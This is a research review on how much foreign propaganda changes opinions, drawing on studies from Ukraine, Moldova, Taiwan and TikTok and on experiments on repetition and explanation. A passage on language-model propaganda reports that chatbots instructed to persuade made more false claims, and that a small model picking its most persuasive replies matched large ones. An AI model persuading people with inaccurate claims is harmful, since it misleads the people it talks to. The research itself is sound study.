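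The comparison also understates the effect on an individual viewer, because many people who can receive a channel never watch it. Suppose reception raises the pro-Russian vote in a village by two percentage points and the share of people who watch by 25. If the broadcasts influence only people who watch, the effect on the extra viewers is 2 ÷ 0.25, or eight points.

Ukraine held presidential and parliamentary elections in 2014, soon after President Viktor Yanukovych abandoned office and Russia annexed Crimea. Peisakhin and Rozenas studied the effect of Russian television on these elections, using precinct returns and a survey of viewing habits, attitudes and votes. Pro-Russian parties and candidates did substantially better on average where people could receive Russian television. The survey showed that attitudes had changed too, so the channels did more than bring existing supporters to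 the polls.

The broadcasts affected people very differently depending on their earlier loyalties. Voters who had supported pro-Russian candidates in the past moved further in that direction. Those who disliked Russia either didn't change or moved away from it. The average came out in Russia's favour because the border region had many voters of the first kind. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Russian television adds ten points to the pro-Russian vote among friendly voters and takes five away among hostile ones:

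| Friendly voters in the area | Gain from friendly voters | Loss from hostile voters | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | +7.0 | −1.5 | +5.5 |
| 50 per cent | +5.0 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| 33 per cent | +3.3 | −3.3 | 0 |

In the last row, every group moved and the two sides grew further apart, but a researcher who measured only the average would report that the broadcasts did nothing. Peisakhin told Hromadske, in *This Is What Russian Propaganda Really Does To People*, that biased coverage tends to entrench existing political divides. He thinks countering it directly, as Ukraine and Western governments had tried to do, might therefore backfire.

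Russian messages moved sympathetic voters in Ukraine but not sympathetic Republicans on Twitter. The difference in exposure probably explains much of this, since someone who watches the evening news on a Russian channel sees far more propaganda than someone who sees ten posts in eight months. Ukraine's sympathetic voters also had to decide whom to support after their president fled, whereas most Republicans already had a candidate and the campaign urged them to do what they already planned to do.

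### Television and social media compared

Maschmeyer, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *Donetsk don't tell*, compared television and Telegram in Ukraine. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, they asked 903 Ukrainians about 15 claims that Russia had promoted, for example that Western capitalists wanted to buy up Ukraine's land. People who watched three television channels owned by Viktor Medvedchuk, an ally of Vladimir Putin, were more likely to agree with 14 of the 15. Readers of five anonymous Telegram channels, which Ukrainian journalists had called a Russian invasion of the platform, were no more likely than others to agree with any of the claims.

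The Telegram channels had only about 428,000 subscribers in a country of 44 million, and only about 18 per cent of their messages carried any of the claims. The two channels that Ukrainian intelligence attributed to Russian intelligence made the claims even less often, in 9 and 5 per cent of their messages.

Unlike Peisakhin and Rozenas, Maschmeyer and colleagues had to compare people who had chosen their own channels. They replied that self-selection should have produced the same pattern on Telegram. This is only partly convincing, because people may read a gossipy anonymous channel for reasons that have little to do with Russia. For all 15 claims, more people agreed with the claim than remembered hearing it. For the most familiar one, 38 per cent of the sample remembered hearing it and 53 per cent agreed with it. Some may have forgotten hearing it, but many Ukrainians seem to have found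 the claims plausible on first hearing. A poll that counted everyone who agreed with a Russian claim as persuaded by Russia would therefore greatly overstate its influence.

Social media look more important in a newer case, Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. Good Authority's *Despite Russian meddling, Moldova's pro-Europe party wins a majority* (2025) reports an online survey of 739 Moldovans in the week before the vote. Among people over 40, frequent users of Telegram, TikTok and the Russian network VKontakte were more likely to support the two main pro-Russian groups, even after the researchers allowed for language, region and education. People under 40 rarely supported them, however much they used social media. On Telegram the link appeared only among regular churchgoers, which fits reports that Orthodox priests had spread pro-Russian messages there after free trips to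 Moscow.

The pattern may still come from older Moldovans who liked Russia and went looking for others who agreed. The governing pro-European party kept its majority with 55 of 101 seats, down from 61. Nobody knows how Moldovans would have voted without the campaign, so we can't tell whether it failed or cost the party several seats. DFRLab's *Foreign and domestic* (2026), which covers elections in Moldova, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan, maps the platforms and messages that foreign and local campaigners used. Such maps help investigators find campaigns, but they measure activity and reach rather than changes in opinion.

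### Whether the fear outruns the evidence

Gavin Wilde, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks people have confused the amount of foreign propaganda with its results. In *From Panic to Policy*, he argues that if scholars with plenty of data still can't say how media change people's minds, foreign intelligence services can't know either. He cites Eady and colleagues, as well as the American military's propaganda in Afghanistan, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars and had mixed success.

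Wilde also thinks the fear of manipulation does damage. Leaders who believe that foreigners can easily manipulate voters may stop trusting the voters, blame foreign enemies for problems at home, and restrict speech. They may also help the foreign state, since people who hear that Russia can swing elections have reason to distrust the results. He recommends that governments ignore more of the propaganda and earn trust in other ways. In a survey of 22 democracies, people trusted institutions more when they could take part in decisions, politicians responded to them, and they saw less corruption.

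Wilde's account of the evidence on posts is mostly right, and people who used to fight these campaigns professionally have reached similar views. In Tech Policy Press' *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts*, Olga Belogolova, who led Meta's policy work on influence operations, and other experts called for "right-sizing" the threat. But his inference from scholars' ignorance is weak, because a state can repeat what seems to work without understanding why, just as farmers bred better cattle for centuries without knowing any genetics. A lack of consensus should also make people less sure that propaganda fails. Wilde doesn't claim that it always fails. He accepts that secretly released scandals may have swung some elections, and he expects propaganda to work more often indirectly, together with other causes, than by itself.

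Critics can reply that small averages may hide large effects in some groups, and the Ukrainian study is good evidence for this. That doesn't show that every small average hides such a group. Bail and colleagues found no substantial differences by party, political interest or Twitter use, though with 44 people they could have detected only very large ones.

Another reply is that surveys of ordinary people sample the wrong audience. Jack Watling, a British military analyst, told Canadian members of parliament that Russian operations are aimed at elites, "people like yourselves" (testimony on openparliament.ca). He said the posts create the appearance of a body of opinion that politicians can use. The archives show that the KGB and the CIA also cared about influential people, and a random sample of 1,496 Twitter users would contain few ministers or editors. But Watling was describing what Russia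 was trying to do. Showing that it succeeded would require evidence that a politician changed a policy because of a message.

Campaigns may also aim to create distrust more than to change opinions. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, since many came to doubt whether the 2016 election was legitimate. On this account, a campaign can fail to persuade its readers and still serve its sponsor, which is compatible with Wilde's warning about alarm. The theory is hard to refute, however, because a campaign would count as successful whether or not it persuaded anyone. A fair test would compare people's trust in elections before and after they heard about a foreign campaign, separately from whether they had seen any of its posts.

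### What commentators can do

Eady and colleagues identified Russian posts from a list of Russian accounts that Twitter had published. That list wouldn't include a real American commentator whom Russia secretly paid, as in the Tenet case, so the researchers would have missed him or counted him as ordinary domestic content. For the same reason, nobody has measured what Tenet's audience came to believe.

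The closest evidence comes from American creators with no foreign sponsor. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Between August and December 2024, they encouraged some participants to follow five progressive-minded creators. Some of these creators talked mainly about politics, while others mostly covered subjects like food or fashion and occasionally mentioned a policy issue. Other participants followed creators who avoided politics, and a control group followed nobody new. Recommendations alone changed viewing only modestly, so the researchers paid some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators they were following.

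The participants who took quizzes watched 11 to 15 videos by each creator. By the election, those who followed progressive creators held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those who followed non-political ones. Their donations also shifted by around ten percentage points towards liberal causes. Part of the gap in policy views came from the non-political group becoming more conservative, probably because the quizzes led them to use social media more at a time when right-wing content was doing well. The progressive creators had no clear effect on whether people voted or protested.

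An effect of 0.1 is small, but it is larger than most campaign advertising achieves, and Bail and colleagues couldn't have detected it. The creators who rarely discussed politics seem to have been more persuasive per political video, and participants rated them as more trustworthy. The effects also appear larger among people who started out disagreeing, which goes against the idea that only sympathetic people can be persuaded. However, participants were paid $20 a fortnight, so those who disliked a creator had a reason to keep watching that they would not have in ordinary life.

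A foreign state that hires an established commentator gets an audience that already trusts him, so it doesn't need to pay people to watch. Chmel and colleagues therefore think that real followers might respond more strongly than the followers they paid. But the commentator's fans may already agree with him, which leaves less room to change their opinions. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) uses pro-China influencers on TikTok to examine a separate question, whether a foreign government's messages would work as well as a progressive creator's.

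### Education and political interest

Field studies provide little evidence on whether educated people are easier to persuade. The Moldovan survey's estimates controlled for education, which removes the influence of education from the comparison but doesn't show whether graduates responded differently from everyone else. Peisakhin and Rozenas divided voters by their past loyalties rather than by education.

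Bail and colleagues found that the people most likely to interact with Russian accounts had one-sided networks, were very interested in politics, and used Twitter often. This supports part of Ellul's theory, that people who follow public affairs closely meet more propaganda. He also expected them to accept more of it, but contact with the Russian accounts had no more effect on people who followed the news closely or had a college degree than on others. This is weak evidence against him, because the study found no effect on anyone and had few people to divide into groups.

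Chmel and colleagues tested whether what people watched changed their political knowledge. By the end, participants who followed progressive creators knew more about politics than the control group and had moved towards the creators' views. Those who followed non-political creators also learned more about politics, but moved to the right.

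## Experiments on repetition, simple explanations and machine-written persuasion

Field studies sometimes show that a campaign influenced people, but rarely why. Experiments can test one mental shortcut at a time, such as trusting what sounds familiar or what is easy to follow. Researchers can also give participants an intelligence test to see whether the shortcut misleads high scorers less.

### Why a repeated claim seems truer

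In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked people to rate the truth of trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time and others only once. Over the three sessions, people rated the repeated statements as increasingly true, whether or not they were. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In most later experiments, participants read some statements, do an unrelated task, and then judge a list in which half the statements are repeated and half are new. Researchers measure the effect as the difference between the average ratings of the repeated and new statements.

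The usual explanation is that people find a statement easier to take in the second time and treat the ease as a sign of truth. This is often sensible, because a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so people probably come across the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The shortcut fails when somebody repeats a falsehood on purpose.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found a significant effect in 96 per cent of studies, a rate so high that researchers had probably left some failures unpublished. After correcting for unpublished results, they estimated that repetition raised a statement's truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move it from the middle of the ratings to about the 64th percentile.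 For news headlines, which are closer to propaganda than trivia is, the estimate was only 0.17, or about the 57th percentile. Readers can often judge whether a headline is plausible, whereas researchers usually pick trivia that hardly anybody knows.

The first few repetitions of a claim seem to increase belief in it the most. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising. But van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, conclude that the largest gains come early. A sponsor would therefore gain more by showing a claim three times to many people than thirty times to a few, and the Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 did the opposite. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory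 of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first read the statements, and found the effect of repetition each time, though it weakened with delay.

Someone who moves from "probably false" to "possibly true" when a psychologist asks isn't necessarily convinced of the claim, and may never think of it again. Van der Linden and colleagues also report that misinformation changes attitudes much less than it changes beliefs.

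### Whether knowledge or intelligence protects people

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made falsehoods seem truer even to people who knew enough to reject them. One such falsehood was that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition works only on people who don't know the answer.

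Fazio and colleagues compared two accounts of how this happens. In the memory-first account, people look for the answer in memory and go by ease only if they can't find it. In the ease-first account, they accept a statement that feels easy and search their memory only if it doesn't. Suppose a woman can recall the right answer nine times out of ten, and otherwise guesses "true" half the time. She will call a new falsehood true 5 per cent of the time. Now suppose that repetition makes a falsehood feel easy one time in five:

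| | New falsehood | Repeated falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Memory first | 5 per cent | 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 6 per cent |
| Ease first | 5 per cent | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24 per cent |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the order matters for well-informed people. If they check their memory first, their knowledge protects them almost completely, but if they first judge a claim by how easy it feels, their knowledge protects them only when the claim feels unfamiliar. The 2015 data fitted the ease-first account better.

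*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. The researchers improved both accounts and applied them to seven older data sets, and neither came out clearly ahead. In a new experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. Repetition raised belief in the true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, in the plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and in the obvious ones by 0.17. The memory-first account fitted these results well and the ease-first account fitted them badly. In a second experiment, 126 students read a hint before each statement. Useful hints made them much better at telling true statements from false ones but did not reduce the effect of repetition. Knowledge therefore seems to help most against plainly absurd claims, and less against the plausible ones a competent propagandist would choose.

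Knowledge and conviction don't remove the effect on political subjects either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found it among people who accepted the science. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, found it even among people whose job is to review false claims.

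*Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences* (De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, 2020) reports seven studies, with 2,196 people, that tested whether intelligence helps people resist the effect of repetition. Depending on the study, participants took an intelligence test or the Cognitive Reflection Test, or answered questions about whether they trusted their intuition. Repetition made statements seem truer in all seven. In one study, students called 64 per cent of the repeated statements true and 42 per cent of the new ones. In another, which used political headlines, repetition raised the average rating only from 1.92 to 2.01 on a four-point scale. Neither intelligence nor analytical thinking predicted how much repetition swayed a person. The data on intelligence were about 21 times as likely if there was no link as if there was one.

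Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, suspect that many experiments measure individuals too poorly to find such links. If a person judges only ten old statements and ten new ones, luck has a large influence on the difference between her two averages. Zajdler and Schnuerch calculate the reliability of her score, which is the correlation they would expect if the same people took the test twice, as

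ρ = γ² ÷ (γ² + 2/L).

L is the number of old statements each person judges, with an equal number of new ones. γ measures how much people really differ from one another, compared with the random variation in a single answer. Its median across the data sets examined was 0.41, so γ² is about 0.17. Four of the seven studies by De keersmaecker and colleagues used ten old and ten new statements, which would give a reliability of 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.2), or about 0.46. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of −0.30 between intelligence and the effect would show up as about −0.20. This is a rough guide, because those four studies asked for true-or-false answers and the median comes from studies with rating scales. But it suggests that the studies could have missed a small protective effect of intelligence and would probably have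 detected a strong one.

What people do when they first read a claim seems to matter more than how clever they are. Ye and colleagues found a repetition effect of 0.47 when participants only read the statements, but 0.10 when they had to judge each one's truth straight away, though the benefit of judging seems to wear off after about two days. The smaller effect fits Pennycook and Rand's view that people do better when they stop to think. But people who score well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, who are supposed to stop and think without a reminder, were no less susceptible to repetition than anyone else. A general warning that some statements might be false made no clear difference.

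### Easy explanations and the feeling of understanding

Like repetition, easily readable colours and rhyme make a statement easier to take in, and people judge it to be truer. A photograph can also make a claim seem truer even if it proves nothing, as when a picture of a giraffe appears beside a claim about how giraffes sleep. Psychologists call this effect "truthiness". *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* (2020) replicated it in five experiments and found very little sign that people who enjoy thinking hard were less susceptible.

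Simplicity can make explanations more appealing in a similar way. In 2007 the psychologist Tania Lombrozo told people about an alien with two symptoms, which either one disease or two separate diseases could explain. Most preferred the single disease, and many stuck with it even when the figures she gave them made two diseases more likely. But when researchers later collected answers to everyday questions from the internet, readers tended to rate the more complicated explanations as better. Perhaps people want explanations that are easy to follow but seem to have taken some effort.

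In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an irrelevant sentence about the brain added. The extra sentence made bad explanations more satisfying to people with no training and to students taking a neuroscience course. It did not fool experts in the field, so sophistication did help in this case, but it took more than one course. Others have since replicated the effect of the added text, but ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people found that adding a picture of a brain had almost no effect.

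People can also feel they understand something when nobody has explained it to them. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked graduate students at Yale how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After the students had to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, because people notice at once if they can't name a capital. With a lock, they can picture the key turning and mistake the picture for knowledge of the mechanism.

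Education doesn't stop people from overestimating how well they understand a subject, and may sometimes make the problem worse. In 2016 Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject, seemingly because they judged by what they had once known. An economics graduate who hears a foreign-funded commentator discuss sanctions may feel qualified to judge the argument for the same reason.

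The illusion has replicated well, but its best-known political application has not. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans to explain in detail how policies such as a flat tax would work. The participants became less sure that they understood the policies, and their opinions became less extreme. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated these experiments with just over 1,000 people and published the results in 2021. Their participants also reported understanding policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions did not become more moderate.

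These experiments partly support Nguyen's theory that manipulators exploit the feeling of clarity, since people do mistake ease for understanding. But Nguyen also predicts that people stop looking for evidence once a matter feels clear, and ratings of how satisfying an explanation is can't show whether they stopped.

### Propaganda from language models

Propagandists can now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write their material. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3, a 2020 model that is primitive by today's standards. They took articles from real covert foreign campaigns, had GPT-3 write articles making the same points, and asked Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim. About 24 per cent of people who had read nothing agreed, compared with 47 per cent of those who read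 the original propaganda and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals when a person fluent in English improved the instructions or discarded the weakest articles.

The researchers chose claims that few people had thought about and asked for opinions straight after people had read one side, so these figures don't mean that propaganda converts a quarter of its readers. The comparison between human-written and machine-written propaganda is more informative, because both were tested under the same favourable conditions.

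*Generative propaganda* examines a real case, DC Weekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After the site started using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment with its articles on the war in Ukraine, those published after the change were about as persuasive as those published before. AI mainly let this sponsor produce more propaganda with the same effort, which matters less if hardly anyone visits the site.

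Chatbots can also respond to people's arguments. In the largest experiments so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which were instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted ratings 41 per cent more than a 200-word message by the same model, a difference of 2.9 points.

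Chatbots were most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence, moving people 10.6 points, against 8.3 when simply told to be persuasive. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across the different approaches, each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Personal information, which many people fear chatbots will use to target each person's weaknesses, added only about 0.4 points.

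The cost was accuracy. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78 per cent of the time under other instructions, but only 62 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to use information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
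| Change among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16 per cent | 30 per cent |

Someone talking to the most persuasive chatbot would therefore hear six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. The falsehoods don't seem to have made the chatbot more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The models apparently ran short of good evidence and used bad evidence as well.

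A state wouldn't need an advanced model to do this. Hackenburg and colleagues took a model small enough to run on a laptop, had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, about the same as that of a far larger commercial model.

People who disagreed at first changed their views most, partly because they had more room to move. This is still hard to reconcile with the idea that propaganda works only on those who already agree. It fits Mercier's view that people listen to what look like good reasons, even from the other side. It fits less well with his view that they are good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, because nobody can check 22 claims in a few minutes.

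This might make educated people unusually good targets, since they have learned to respect evidence, but they may also know enough to notice the false claims. The main results don't settle this, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared models and instructions and reported average effects across all participants. To find out whether graduates or politically knowledgeable people changed their opinions less, researchers would need to compare them with other participants who discussed the same issue with the same model and started with similar opinions.

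A short warning about chatbot persuasion can make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to chatbots that argued against their views. Some first read a short warning that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade, and that such models may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48 per cent. In the second of the two studies, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference beyond the general warning.

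The true benefit could be larger than half. People who give an extreme answer often give a slightly milder one when asked again, so part of the change would have happened without any persuasion, and a warning can't prevent that part. But the warning may also have made people resist good arguments. Participants' general trust in AI didn't fall significantly, but Orchinik and Rand didn't compare their reactions to true and false claims, so the warning may have improved people's discernment or only made them more sceptical of all claims. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that people are harder for a chatbot to persuade if they think it is politically biased.

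Warnings protected people much more against chatbots' arguments than against repetition. This may be because people can discount an argument once they know its purpose, but can't easily tell how much of a claim's familiarity comes from having heard it before.

### What short online experiments leave out

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained, which is a lot for a single conversation. Nobody knows what would happen if the same people talked to the chatbot every week for a year. The effects might add up, as Ellul would have expected, or people might get bored or learn to recognise the chatbot's methods.

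The participants also heard only one side. Outside the laboratory, a false claim about Ukraine competes with what people hear from news reports, relatives and other propagandists. In the Twitter study of the 2016 election, posts from national news media far outnumbered the Russian ones. If two rival campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out, even though an experiment on either one alone would show a large effect.

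Finally, people outside experiments can ignore the message. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants averaged seven turns of conversation when only two were required, so many must have found it interesting. But they had already agreed to take part in a paid study. If only one person in a hundred chose to have such a conversation, an average effect of 9.4 points would move the whole population by 0.09 points, and about 0.04 would remain after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to sit through long political discussions a critical bottleneck.

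## Experiments on hidden and disclosed sponsors

The experiments on repetition and chatbots varied what people read or how often they read it, but testing whether it matters who seems to be speaking requires varying the speaker or what the audience knows about him. The cleanest test would have one person say the same things to two audiences, only one of which knew that a foreign state was paying him. Researchers have come close by comparing a state's own broadcasters with speakers who seem independent, and by adding labels to a state's messages.

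### Pro-China influencers on TikTok

For *Foreign influencer operations*, the political scientists Trevor Incerti, Jonathan Elkobi and Daniel Mattingly first looked for TikTok accounts that praise China. In February 2025 they searched for "#China" from ten new accounts, so that earlier viewing would not affect the results, and followed links from the accounts they found to others. This gave them about 40,000 videos from 23,000 accounts. They checked by hand the accounts that often mentioned China, and kept those that portrayed it positively and had made at least three of their ten latest videos about it. After they removed known state media, 204 accounts remained.

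Around 10 per cent of these influencers' videos had at least 2.5 million views, compared with 5 per cent of the videos from 24 Chinese state media accounts. Even so, pro-China influencers rarely appear in people's feeds relative to non-political videos.

The researchers chose the 204 accounts for their content and could not observe payments from a government. Most of the account holders may have no sponsor. TikTok pays popular creators according to their views, and Incerti and colleagues estimate that the accounts eligible for such payments typically earned $400 to $800 a month. The most successful one may have earned between $62,000 and $125,000. A vlogger can therefore make a living from videos that praise China without any help from Beijing. Others fall somewhere between paid agents and fans, since China also runs media tours, studios and competitions with cash prizes for foreign influencers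 (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2023).

To measure how the videos affect viewers, the researchers built a working copy of the TikTok app and recruited about 8,600 Americans to spend four minutes in it. Some feeds contained real videos by the influencers, others contained real clips from Chinese state media, and a third group of participants saw only unrelated clips, such as nature scenes. A fifth of the participants had to watch every video, while the rest could skip. Afterwards everyone rated China on a four-point scale from very unfavourable to very favourable.

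| Change in favourability, compared with unrelated videos | Influencers | State media |
|---|---|---|
| People who could skip | +0.21 | −0.09 |
| People who had to watch | +0.17 | −0.09 (may be chance) |
| For each extra minute watched | +0.1 | −0.05 |

A change of 0.21 is equivalent to about one viewer in five moving up a step, for example from "somewhat unfavourable" to "somewhat favourable". The per-minute figure of 0.1 comes from comparing the effect of receiving a feed with the time people spent on its China videos. Dividing 0.21 by 0.1 suggests that they spent about two of their four minutes on those videos.

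The figure per minute does not scale up to longer viewing. At a constant 0.1 a minute, half an hour of videos would move everyone from one end of the scale to the other. People who had to watch for the full four minutes moved by 0.17, not the 0.4 expected at a constant rate. Perhaps the first minute or two produces most of the effect, or people who choose to keep watching are more receptive.

The influencers improved opinions of China's economy most, by 0.23 standard deviations, and opinions of its political system by 0.15. But they did not change people's willingness to act. Whatever they had watched, participants were about equally likely to follow a link to an Amnesty International petition condemning the Chinese government for the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. This fits Mercier's view that people often take up beliefs without doing much about them. However, the petition would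 have been a hard test for any four-minute feed, because someone can come to admire Chinese trains and still condemn a massacre.

Incerti and colleagues had predicted that less educated people would change their minds more, but they found little difference by education, age or politics. This is good evidence that graduates were not immune, but weaker evidence that education made no difference. The standard error of the main estimate was about 0.03. If the researchers split their sample into a more and a less educated half, the standard error of the difference between the halves would be about 0.06, and they could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.17 or more. That is almost as large as the effect itself, so they could have missed a moderate protective effect of education.

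### Whether the speaker or the message made the difference

The experiment can't confirm the obvious explanation, that viewers trusted an influencer and distrusted a government, because the influencers and the broadcasters also said different things. The influencer videos with the largest effects included a travel guide to Chengdu, a video about a family-friendly electric car and an explanation of why China supposedly has no homelessness. The state clips that most harmed China's image included the Foreign Ministry's response to American tariffs and footage of Chinese troops marching in Moscow. Estimates for single videos are rough because each person saw several.

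| | Mostly praise for China | Praise mixed with criticism of the US and displays of power |
|---|---|---|
| Influencer, no label | Favourability rose | Not tested |
| State media, labelled | Not tested | Favourability fell |

An experiment that tested all four combinations of speaker and message would show how much each matters. For example, a Foreign Ministry spokesman could praise electric cars, and a likeable vlogger could complain about tariffs.

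Other results give a few clues to why the influencers were more persuasive than state media. People watched an average of 28 per cent of each influencer video and 27 per cent of each state media video, so the influencers' advantage didn't come from holding attention better. Chinese influencers persuaded Americans about as well as American and European ones did, which suggests that a familiar nationality wasn't the reason either. State media clips left people more upset and less inspired than unrelated videos did, as one might expect when a foreign government criticises their country.

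An entertaining style doesn't seem to be enough by itself to win people over. *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* analyses seven million posts by 96 state-owned media accounts in China and reports two experiments. The accounts posted far more entertainment over the past decade, but this didn't increase engagement or attachment to the government, and it alienated people who wanted serious news. Those audiences were Chinese and knew they were reading state media, so the findings may not apply to Americans on TikTok.

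The TikTok experiment also wasn't quite a test of a hidden sponsor, because the researchers told all participants beforehand that they might see content from the Chinese government. The influencers therefore persuaded people who had some reason to be suspicious. After the participants had answered the questions about China, the researchers explained that the creators might be independent or might have had government support. Asking the questions again at that point would have given a first rough measure of how much people change their minds when they learn that a video they liked may have had a sponsor.

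### Chinese state media in nineteen countries

The backlash against state media surprised the researchers, two of whom had earlier found the opposite. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2025) showed real Chinese and American government messages to people in 19 countries on six continents. The sample had more than 6,000 people, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. According to the news site Domino Theory, one group watched four clips from CGTN, China's international broadcaster, another watched four from American outlets such as Voice of America, a third watched two of each, and a control group watched nature videos.

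The Chinese clips persuaded many viewers. The Diplomat (2024) reports that 54 per cent of those who watched only Chinese clips preferred the Chinese political model to the American one, compared with 16 per cent of the control group. For the economic model, the figures were 58 and 30 per cent. The viewers answered shortly after watching, without hearing opposing arguments.

SCCEI's *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, reports that preference for China's system rose by only 6 percentage points among people who saw both countries' messages, compared with 38 points among people who saw only Chinese clips. The comparison is approximate because the brief summarises a 2023 draft and the people who saw both sides watched two Chinese clips instead of four.

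Several differences could explain why CGTN persuaded people in one experiment and annoyed them in the other. One is that the questions differed, and a viewer may come to think that China's government delivers growth without liking China any better. The Americans who had to watch state media on the copied app showed a hint of this. Their opinion of China's political system rose slightly while their general opinion of China fell, though both changes were close to what chance could produce.

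The clips and the audiences differed too. SCCEI attributes the Chinese messages' success to their theme, that the government delivers growth, stability and policies that respond to people's needs. The successful influencers on TikTok also talked mostly about prosperity. But many of the state media clips that Americans saw in 2025 criticised the United States during a trade dispute. A Kenyan or a Peruvian watching Chinese and American clips would be comparing two foreign systems, while an American might feel that a rival was attacking her country.

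If this explanation is right, hiding the sponsor matters less when the audience welcomes the message. People in the 19 countries responded warmly to clips from a state broadcaster, so the influencers on TikTok may have owed much of their success to their cheerful subject. Researchers could test this by showing Americans the state's own cheerful clips.

### Who would choose to watch

Both experiments showed Chinese state media to people who might never have looked for it. Naoki Egami, Donald Green, Eunji Kim and Daniel Mattingly examined this problem in a 2025 paper on foreign propaganda. According to Incerti and colleagues' summary of the paper, CGTN was most persuasive to the people least likely to choose to watch it, while those who did choose it already felt warmly towards China.

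A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter whether people choose what they watch. Suppose 5 per cent of people would choose to watch a channel and it would move them by 0.02 points, while it would move the other 95 per cent by 0.3 points if they saw it. An experiment that makes everyone watch would find an average effect of about 0.29 points. When people choose for themselves, the average change across the population would be 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001 points.

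This gives a state a reason to have other people speak for it. An influencer's video starts playing in someone's feed even if they never chose a Chinese channel. On the copied app, Americans watched a larger share of each Chinese state media clip than of each popular entertainment clip, so someone who would never look up CGTN might still watch 20 seconds of it if it appeared in their feed.

### A Taiwanese newspaper with friends in Beijing

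A state can also reach people through a local outlet they already know. In 2008 Tsai Eng-meng, a Taiwanese billionaire with large business interests in mainland China, bought the *China Times* group, which includes a newspaper and two television networks. Media scholars and former employees say the group has taken editorial instructions from Beijing, and investigations have reported Chinese subsidies. *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* (Kao, 2026) tested the group's influence before Taiwan's presidential election of January 2020.

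Kao paid some participants to read the group's political news on a special website for two weeks, and others to read its entertainment news. He surveyed them before and after, and tracked their browsing to check whether they did the reading. Since everyone read the same outlet, a difference between the political and entertainment readers must come from the political coverage and not from the outlet's name.

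The outlet gave extensive, favourable coverage to Han Kuo-yu, Beijing's preferred candidate. Among participants who did not at first intend to vote for Han, 15.9 per cent shifted measurably towards him, far more than most studies of election campaigns would lead one to expect. The shift occurred mainly among people without a party and those already friendly to China. Sceptics of Beijing hardly changed their views of the candidates, and their attitudes to China hardened. Han lost to the incumbent, Tsai Ing-wen, with 38.6 per cent of the vote to her 57.1 per cent.

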